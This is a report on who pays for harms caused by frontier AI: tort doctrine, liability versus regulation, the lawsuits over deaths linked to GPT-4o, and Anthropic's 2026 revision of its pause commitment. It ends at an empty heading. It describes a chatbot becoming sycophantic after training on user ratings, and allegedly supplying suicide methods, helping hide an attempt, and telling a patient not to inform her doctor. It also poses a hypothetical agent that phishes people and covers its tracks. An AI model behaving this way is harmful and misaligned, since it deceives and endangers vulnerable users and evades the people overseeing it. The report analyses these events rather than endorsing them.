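# Who pays for the harms of frontier AI: regulation, liability and the costs developers leave to others

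## What it means for an AI developer to shift costs onto others

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There are few such companies. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and puts the spending of these companies and their cloud-computing partners at hundreds of billions of dollars. The developers earn revenue from subscribers and from businesses that build on their models, but the harm done by a model, or by a company in making it, can fall on people who get no share of that revenue. Whether the company then has to pay depends on which legal rule applies, what the injured person can prove, and how much money the company has.

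An externalised cost is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. The standard example is a factory that saves money by dumping its waste in a river, leaving towns downstream to pay for clean water. An AI developer can shift costs onto five groups. Users may come to harm by relying on a model's output. People who have never used the model may lose money to a criminal who used it. A developer may copy authors' books to train a model without paying them. Workers may lose pay when an employer hands their tasks to software, and neighbours may breathe exhaust from the turbines that power a data centre.

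Workers' losses fit the definition least well. Economists usually distinguish losses that come through the market from losses such as pollution, because the employer or its customers gain roughly what the worker loses. Nobody can ordinarily sue over a job lost to a cheaper method.

Unlike the other groups, users have some market leverage over the developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor, while a stranger has no such leverage. But users have less leverage when they know little about a product's risk. Shavell's survey of the economics of liability, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), explains that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they count the expected harm as part of the price, and firms take the right amount of care without legal pressure. If buyers know only the average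 risk across all firms, a firm that spends money on safety cannot charge more for it, and in the model spending on safety falls to zero. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second situation, since few of them can compare the safety of two models.

Benefits spill over to outsiders too. A model that speeds up medical research helps patients who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that the law should account for such gains, because charging a company for all the harm without crediting it for any of the outside benefit could discourage useful work. Weil thinks this worry is overstated, because if the technology is as valuable as its makers expect, they will still want to build it after paying for the damage.

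### Startups with billions in revenue

The press still calls some of these companies startups, though their revenue is in the billions. The word describes how a company finances itself more than how big it is. A startup sells shares to investors, spends the money on growth and accepts years of losses in the hope of large profits later. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown this way. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories have not, since each belongs to a large, profitable corporation.

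Limited liability caps what investors can lose when a company causes harm. A shareholder in a corporation can generally lose only what she paid for her shares. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a developer. If the company grows a hundredfold, the stake is worth $1 billion. If the company causes a disaster, the fund loses $10 million, whether the damage comes to $50 million or $50 billion. The law also does not generally require a company to hold money in reserve for such an event. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that American state statutes typically set no minimum capital for founding a corporation, and that some states had dropped even nominal requirements of $1,000 or less. Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay for a corporation's wrongs, which is called piercing the corporate veil, but investors do not ordinarily have to plan for it.

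### Rules before the harm, lawsuits after it

A government can push these costs back towards the company in two ways. Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing, reporting, audits or permits, with fines for companies that break them. Liability lets an injured person sue after the harm, and a court may order the company to pay damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand, so liability can prevent harm even without a lawsuit.

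Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers understand their models better than any agency does, which favours liability, because a regulator who knows little may demand the wrong precautions. Liability also costs little to run until something goes wrong, but is then expensive. Shavell's 2005 survey reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. The chance that a developer could not pay, or would never face a suit, favours regulation.

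Scholars who write about AI split along these lines. Weil prefers liability because experts disagree so widely about how dangerous the technology is. A legislature that has to settle that disagreement before writing rules may make them too lax or too strict, while damages depend on the harm that actually happens. This is a good argument for liability when courts can measure the harm and companies can afford to pay for it. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the evidence would arrive too late to be useful.

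van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation if they had to choose, and see liability as a stopgap until regulation exists and a supplement to it afterwards. They point out that a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach judgment and that the great majority of viable claims settle first, so courts produce new law slowly. They also describe a perverse effect. Liability deters a company only as far as the company believes its own model to be dangerous, and so the keenest to release may be those who have most badly underestimated the risk. Against this, they grant that regulation can fall behind a fast-moving technology and that an industry may capture its regulator more easily than it can capture the courts of fifty states.

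Ramakrishnan also objects that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their models, because a plaintiff can later use the resulting documents against them. Better drafting would not remove this problem, and society currently depends on developers to find those dangers. He concludes that advance regulation is urgently necessary, with government or neutral outside experts checking the work.

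Few of these writers favour regulation or liability alone. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both generally works better than using either, because regulators may lack information and injurers may escape payment under liability. Courts also often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance counts in the company's favour but does not settle the matter unless the legislature has written a liability shield, a law that protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions.

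### Four forms of liability

Most lawsuits over accidental harm fall under tort law, the rules on wrongs for which victims can claim compensation. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, sets out what a plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, such as when a driver looks at his phone and hits another car. The plaintiff must prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that a sensible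 person could have foreseen the result.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and of someone blasting with dynamite nearby. Someone hit by flying rubble has to prove only that the blasting injured her. Courts reserve strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and are reluctant to add to it. Scholars disagree about whether frontier AI belongs on the list.

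Negligence and strict liability are easiest to compare in Shavell's notation. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, which is smallest at some level of spending *x\**. Under strict liability the company pays *h* after every accident, so its expected cost is also *x + p(x)h* and it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at *x\**, a company that meets the standard pays only *x\**, while one that spends less risks paying for the harm as well, so the company again chooses *x\**. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care if they work perfectly.

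When an accident happens despite due care, the company pays under strict liability and the victims pay under negligence. A careful company under the negligence rule can therefore lawfully leave a cost of *p(x\*)h* with other people each time it engages in the activity, and because it does not bear that cost, it will engage in the activity too much. Weil illustrates this with a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects judges in AI cases, similarly, to ask whether a developer followed established safety practice, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

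Product liability makes a maker liable for harm caused by a defect in a product's manufacture or design, or by missing warnings. A typical case is a water heater that bursts and ruins a house. The plaintiff must show that the defendant sold the product as part of its business, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to show how the defect came about. Lawyers often call product liability strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture, with some parts close to negligence and much variation between states. It is also uncertain whether an AI model is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most common view was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

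Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash in the company car while on company business, the employer may have to pay. The plaintiff must prove both that the driver was at fault and that he was doing his job at the time. Shavell's reasons for the rule are that the employer is often better placed to prevent the accident and usually has more money than the driver. The rule would have to be stretched to cover AI agents. An agent can do things that would be wrongful if an employee did them, but it is not a legal person, so there is no wrongdoer in the ordinary sense whose fault could pass to the company.

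### Why a developer may not pay

A developer can cause harm and pay nothing if no rule covers the harm, the victim cannot prove fault, a contract excludes the claim, or the developer lacks the money to pay.

Tort law developed around physical injury and property damage, but much of the harm AI might cause is neither. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point to damage to the information environment and interference in elections, which may harm everyone slightly but no one in a way a court can measure. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, but victims today cannot count on courts doing so.

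Even where a rule does apply, a victim may be unable to prove her claim. Someone who loses her bank password to a thief may never find out that an AI model was involved, let alone whose. In a harder case, described by Weil, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends out phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user could not have detected this. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and they may be unable to point to one. The developer holds most of the information they would need. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque, and stresses that risks arise during development, before any outsider has seen the model.

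Courts traditionally require the plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If a victim can establish only a 40% chance that her harm came from a particular developer's model, she recovers nothing. Shavell observes that liability gives a company no reason to reduce a risk if it expects the probability that it caused the harm always to stay below 50%. Some courts have instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability, which here would give her 40% of her loss. For the separate problem of proving fault, Ramakrishnan suggests letting the jury decide without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions.

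Contracts can also cut off claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a contract can in certain cases limit the duty to take care, even though the duty does not come from a contract. Such terms bind the users and business customers who agreed to them, but not strangers. Customers could in principle hold out for better protection, but they may not if they underestimate the risk. Shavell's survey explains that such buyers see a full warranty as an unnecessary addition to the price and prefer the cheaper product without one.

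A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly as he treats one that would make him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way.

Suppose an AI developer has $2 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. For simplicity, assume the firm is liable for whatever harm occurs and cares only about expected cost.

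| Invented example, per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment by the firm | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Society gains $500 million from a measure that costs $50 million. The firm can never pay more than the $2 billion it has, so the measure is worth only $10 million to the firm, and it does not adopt it. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or misinformed.

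Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the firm half of one per cent of its assets each year, so it is worth its $50 million cost only if the firm has at least $10 billion. Under negligence, if a court would regard the safeguard as part of reasonable care, a firm that buys it escapes liability altogether. It then saves a full one per cent of its assets, so the safeguard is worth buying once those assets reach $5 billion. This is Shavell's result that negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem, because taking care removes all of the firm's liability instead of part of it. The invented firm has only $2 billion, so neither rule gives it a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

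The leading developers have access to far more than $2 billion, so the example overstates the problem for them at this size of harm. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that liability still cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond its capitalisation, and that judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider full damages unfair or undesirable. A startup's market value is also a poor reserve for paying damages, because much of it rests on expected future sales. A disaster caused by the company's own model would reduce those sales just when victims presented their claims.

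Advance regulation could order the firm to install the safeguard, but society would still bear the remaining $500 million a year of expected harm, and the firm would have no reason to ask whether the activity was worth that much. A tax equal to the expected harm would solve both problems. The firm would owe $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. It might also decide that it could not afford to run the model, which would be the right decision if the model earned less than the harm it was expected to cause. But to set the tax, the government would have to know that the chance of harm was 1%, and nobody knows that probability for frontier AI.

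Shavell lists other remedies, including compulsory insurance and criminal penalties. The most relevant one for companies that depend on outside funding is to extend liability to their backers. A parent corporation or lender that could lose its own assets would have a reason to withhold funds until the firm had bought the safeguard, if it knew enough about the model to ask for it.

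## OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and the injury lawsuits that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4o, for a time the default model in ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened the annual developer conference where it presented new versions of its rival Gemini models. Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths that they connect to GPT-4o. Some of them claim that the harm resulted from OpenAI cutting its safety testing short so that it could announce the model before Google's conference. To win on that argument, they would have to prove that the testing was too short, that longer testing would have exposed the danger, and that the danger caused a death. The evidence for the first point is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

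### The May 2024 launch

Most of what the public knows about the length of the testing comes from employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in July 2024. According to that report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new testing protocol so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had set. The tests took one week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before they began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, a remark that The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* repeats. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

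OpenAI's spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, a document that developers publish on a model's risks, that more than 100 outside testers, speaking a total of 45 languages, worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of this testing took place before the launch and about six weeks after it.

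The two accounts are compatible, because outsiders could have probed early versions of the model for months while OpenAI's own staff had one week for the catastrophic-risk protocol. But that protocol covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so another month of it would probably have found nothing about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager over half a year. The system card's passage on emotional reliance is closer to the subject of the later lawsuits. In it, OpenAI noted that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and recommended further study. The company had therefore seen a mild form of the problem by the summer of 2024, but this did not lead it to hold the model back.

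The plaintiffs make stronger claims about these events, which no court has yet tested. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose case is the best known, allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the release forward to beat Google by a day, compressing months of planned evaluation into seven days (PPC Land). They say this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that Altman personally overrode staff who objected. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide* noted soon after the filing that OpenAI had not directly addressed these allegations. The Post's reporting supports the one-week figure, but only for the catastrophic-risk tests.

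### The April 2025 update

OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly after the launch, making five major updates to the ChatGPT version by May 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the company's account (Willison, 2025). The update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

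After a model's initial training, developers score its answers and reinforce the kinds that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of an older one that had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had said only that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

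Before the release, OpenAI's standard automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in a trial appeared to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

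Users' market leverage over OpenAI did not protect them here, because the company acted on their feedback and made the product worse for some of them. Users rate one reply at a time, and they may give a reassuring reply a thumbs-up regardless of how it affects them over the following months.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and let volunteers try some versions early. A law requiring pre-release testing would have caught this update only if it had covered sycophancy, which few people considered a danger at the time. A more general duty to investigate testers' warnings might have worked better.

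These promises may matter in court because a plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify precautions the company failed to take, and OpenAI has published a list of them. California's evidence code generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. For deaths after May 2025, the post is also evidence of what OpenAI already knew.

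### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Carrier Management (2025) reports his parents' allegations that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, helped him hide an earlier attempt and offered to draft a note. He died two weeks before the flattery update, so it cannot have played any part. OpenAI had also updated the model several times since testing it in May 2024, so the version he used was not quite the one it had tested.

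His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their original *Complaint* and the *First Amended Complaint* that replaced it list the same seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over a defective design and missing warnings, and two are for negligence over the same failings. The fifth is under California's law against unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss and a survival action, which pursues the claim Adam would have had. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Altman, and ten employees and ten investors whom the parents have not yet named. By suing investors, the parents are trying to reach people whom limited liability normally protects. Besides damages, they want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, and automatically end conversations when a user discusses methods of suicide.

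The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI loosened its written rules for the model, which is a more convincing claim than the one about shortened testing. The parents say that OpenAI's earlier guidance told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They say that in May 2024, shortly before the launch, the company instructed the model to stay in such conversations and not change the subject, and that in February 2025 it moved suicide from the list of prohibited subjects to a list of those requiring care. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. If the parents are right, the fault was a deliberate design choice, and more testing would have mattered only if it had changed OpenAI's mind.

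OpenAI has an argument for keeping the model in the conversation, because a chatbot that cuts off a person in despair may leave them with nobody to talk to, and advice for people worried about a friend usually includes letting the friend speak. But it is much harder to defend a model that stays in the conversation and then supplies suicide methods, as the parents say happened.

In its reply to the court, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed any harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reproduces this passage from NBC News. OpenAI also said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years and had sought advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

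"Unforeseeable" is the important word in that list, because a manufacturer is generally liable for uses of its product that it could expect, including careless ones, but not for those it could not. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, but forbidding a use does not by itself make it unforeseeable. California juries can also reduce an award by the share of fault they assign to the injured person, so the misuse argument may lower the damages even if it fails as a complete defence.

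### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time. The figure is rough because, as OpenAI cautioned, such conversations are hard to detect.

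The estimate makes it difficult to call suicidal use unforeseeable, at least from the day OpenAI published it. But it provides almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Many people in distress now talk to a chatbot, so some of the 1.2 million would have been planning suicide without it. Some may be alive because it pointed them to help. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing the rate of suicidal planning among similar people who do not use it.

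OpenAI's figure of 0.15% means that 1,500 in every million users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. Nobody has published a good estimate for otherwise identical non-users, but suppose the figure is 1,000 in every million. If ChatGPT prevents no cases, it is then responsible for 500 of the 1,500, or one in three. A court that knew only this about a particular user would have to find for OpenAI, because the chance that the chatbot made the difference is 33% and the traditional standard is more than 50%. For a plaintiff to win on statistics alone, the rate among users would have to be more than double the rate among non-users.

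Families have better evidence than statistics, because there is a written record of what ChatGPT told the user. A court can read the messages in order and see whether a wish to die became a plan after a particular reply. Courts in California ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT therefore do not defeat his parents' claim, although they give a jury a reason to think that he might have died anyway. His growing use of ChatGPT is also ambiguous, because the chatbot may have deepened his despair, or he may have turned to it more as his despair grew.

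Causation may be easier to prove in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), a Swedish report, says that her parents accuse ChatGPT of drawing up schedules that cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero within weeks, and of advising her not to tell her doctor. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest effective level. Medical evidence can be used to test each step from the advice to the death, although such deaths also occur in patients who take their medicine. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after she died.

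In other cases the user killed somebody else. Police say that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). The estate has to prove both that the chatbot contributed to the killing and that the son's crime does not break the chain of causation between OpenAI and her death. On the second point, courts usually ask whether the company could have foreseen violence of that kind.

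Foreseeability is the strongest part of the claims over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence eight months before the attack, and the company closed it, but she opened a second one. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors were at play. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting. Even if the plaintiffs prove these allegations, they must still show that the police would have acted on a warning and prevented the attack.

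### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed the Raines' complaint in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs, six adults and a teenager, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that one judge handle twelve cases from across California, including the Raines'. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed the Raines' case even though they had filed first.

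In July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The teenager in that headline, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026 aged 15. His parents allege that ChatGPT presented itself to him as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. OpenAI argues that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The court had not settled that question, which also arises in the Character.AI cases.

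Other cases are in federal court, including 37 suits that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs filed, seven in April and thirty in September. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. In November it also argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A week later it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

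The rulings so far concern where and how the cases will proceed. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over the Connecticut killings go ahead alongside the one in state court. He decided only that the two suits were not similar enough for the state case to displace the federal one (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). None of the rulings decides whether OpenAI has to compensate anyone, so for now the families bear the loss.

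Commentators expect the first fight to be over documents. The National Law Review predicted that plaintiffs would demand internal safety evaluations, testers' records and messages about product schedules. Those documents could establish what happened in the week before the 2024 launch, which the public knows about only through anonymous sources. Ramakrishnan fears that companies will stop making such records.

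States have sued too. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and much of their text. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. California sued in November, mainly over a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models, which a later section covers.

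The state suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Under consumer-protection law, a state generally has to prove that a company misled the public, and a court can then impose penalties or order changes without deciding whether the chatbot caused any particular death. These penalties normally go to the state, so the bereaved families would still need their own suits to get compensation.

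### What the terms of use can limit

Everyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms of use. The version for American consumers that took effect in December 2024, and applied when Adam Raine died, caps the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a free user $100. The terms send disputes to private arbitration instead of court unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. They also bar class actions, so a user with a $100 claim would have to pursue it alone.

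These limits are weaker in death and injury cases than their wording suggests. California law does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and its courts do not let a manufacturer contract out of strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. How much of the contract is enforceable therefore depends partly on whether ChatGPT is a product. Minors in California can cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can do so. The Raines could use that rule to challenge the terms their son accepted.

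When an adult user dies, OpenAI's terms of use are less likely to limit a wrongful-death claim than a survival action. The wrongful-death claim belongs to relatives who never agreed to the terms, and California courts have usually refused to hold relatives to an arbitration clause that the dead person accepted. The survival action is the user's own claim, brought by the estate, so the liability cap and the arbitration clause may apply to it.

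OpenAI's terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them. Suzanne Adams's estate is suing over her son's conversations, and the students and teachers of Tumbler Ridge are suing over an account that belonged to someone else. The states are not parties to the terms either.

OpenAI's terms also protect it in part against strangers' claims. They require business customers, as far as the law allows, to indemnify OpenAI, or pay its costs, when an outsider sues over their use of the service. Suppose a small company builds a counselling app on OpenAI's model and the app gives a user's relative cause to sue. The relative can still sue OpenAI, but OpenAI can require the company to pay its costs. If the company has the money, the indemnity gives it a reason to supervise its app, which it may be well placed to do. But it can do little about a flaw in the model itself, which only OpenAI can test and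 repair. If the company goes bankrupt, OpenAI has to bear the cost.

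## Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause promise, and voluntary limits under competition

The catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI hurried through before launching GPT-4o were ones it had set for itself. Most safety limits on frontier models likewise began as voluntary policies that the developers wrote and could rewrite. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's central promise was to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, mainly because it thought stopping alone would do no good while its rivals carried on.

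### The promise of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. It did not cover a death like Adam Raine's. The company ranked models by AI Safety Levels, which it based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required measures against theft and misuse of the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level for which those measures were not ready.

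Anthropic also planned ahead so that it could pause in practice. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and it aimed for the tests to give warning early enough to leave a sixfold margin. It would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training, which is hard for a company that depends on investors. It wrote in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

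Anthropic loosened the policy before 2026. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to act. In May 2025, the month it first activated the third safety level, the company excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from people tricking the public version. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the month it fell due, and no outsider had the power to object.

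### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are fairly modest. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish its assessment of other risks, and pursue a set of security and research goals. The recommendations for the industry include the demanding standards, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

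An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic would still delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely situation.

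Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though this does not commit it to pause. The sentence remains in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where the company describes the April changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a promise of disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report with its judgement of the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and its reasons for going ahead. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report. Outsiders must review the report if the model is highly capable and Anthropic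 has cut so much from the public version that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions. Since late April 2026 Anthropic has also had to arrange a review, public or private, whenever the trust requests one.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board unanimously approved the new version of the policy, according to Slashdot.

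The company had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The research institute RAND also judged one of the safeguards, security strong enough to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

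Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a more uncomfortable reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost and for little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

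This is a flaw in the old policy, since Anthropic was deciding whether to penalise itself. But Anthropic could have given the decision to someone else instead of removing the penalty.

### The critics' reply

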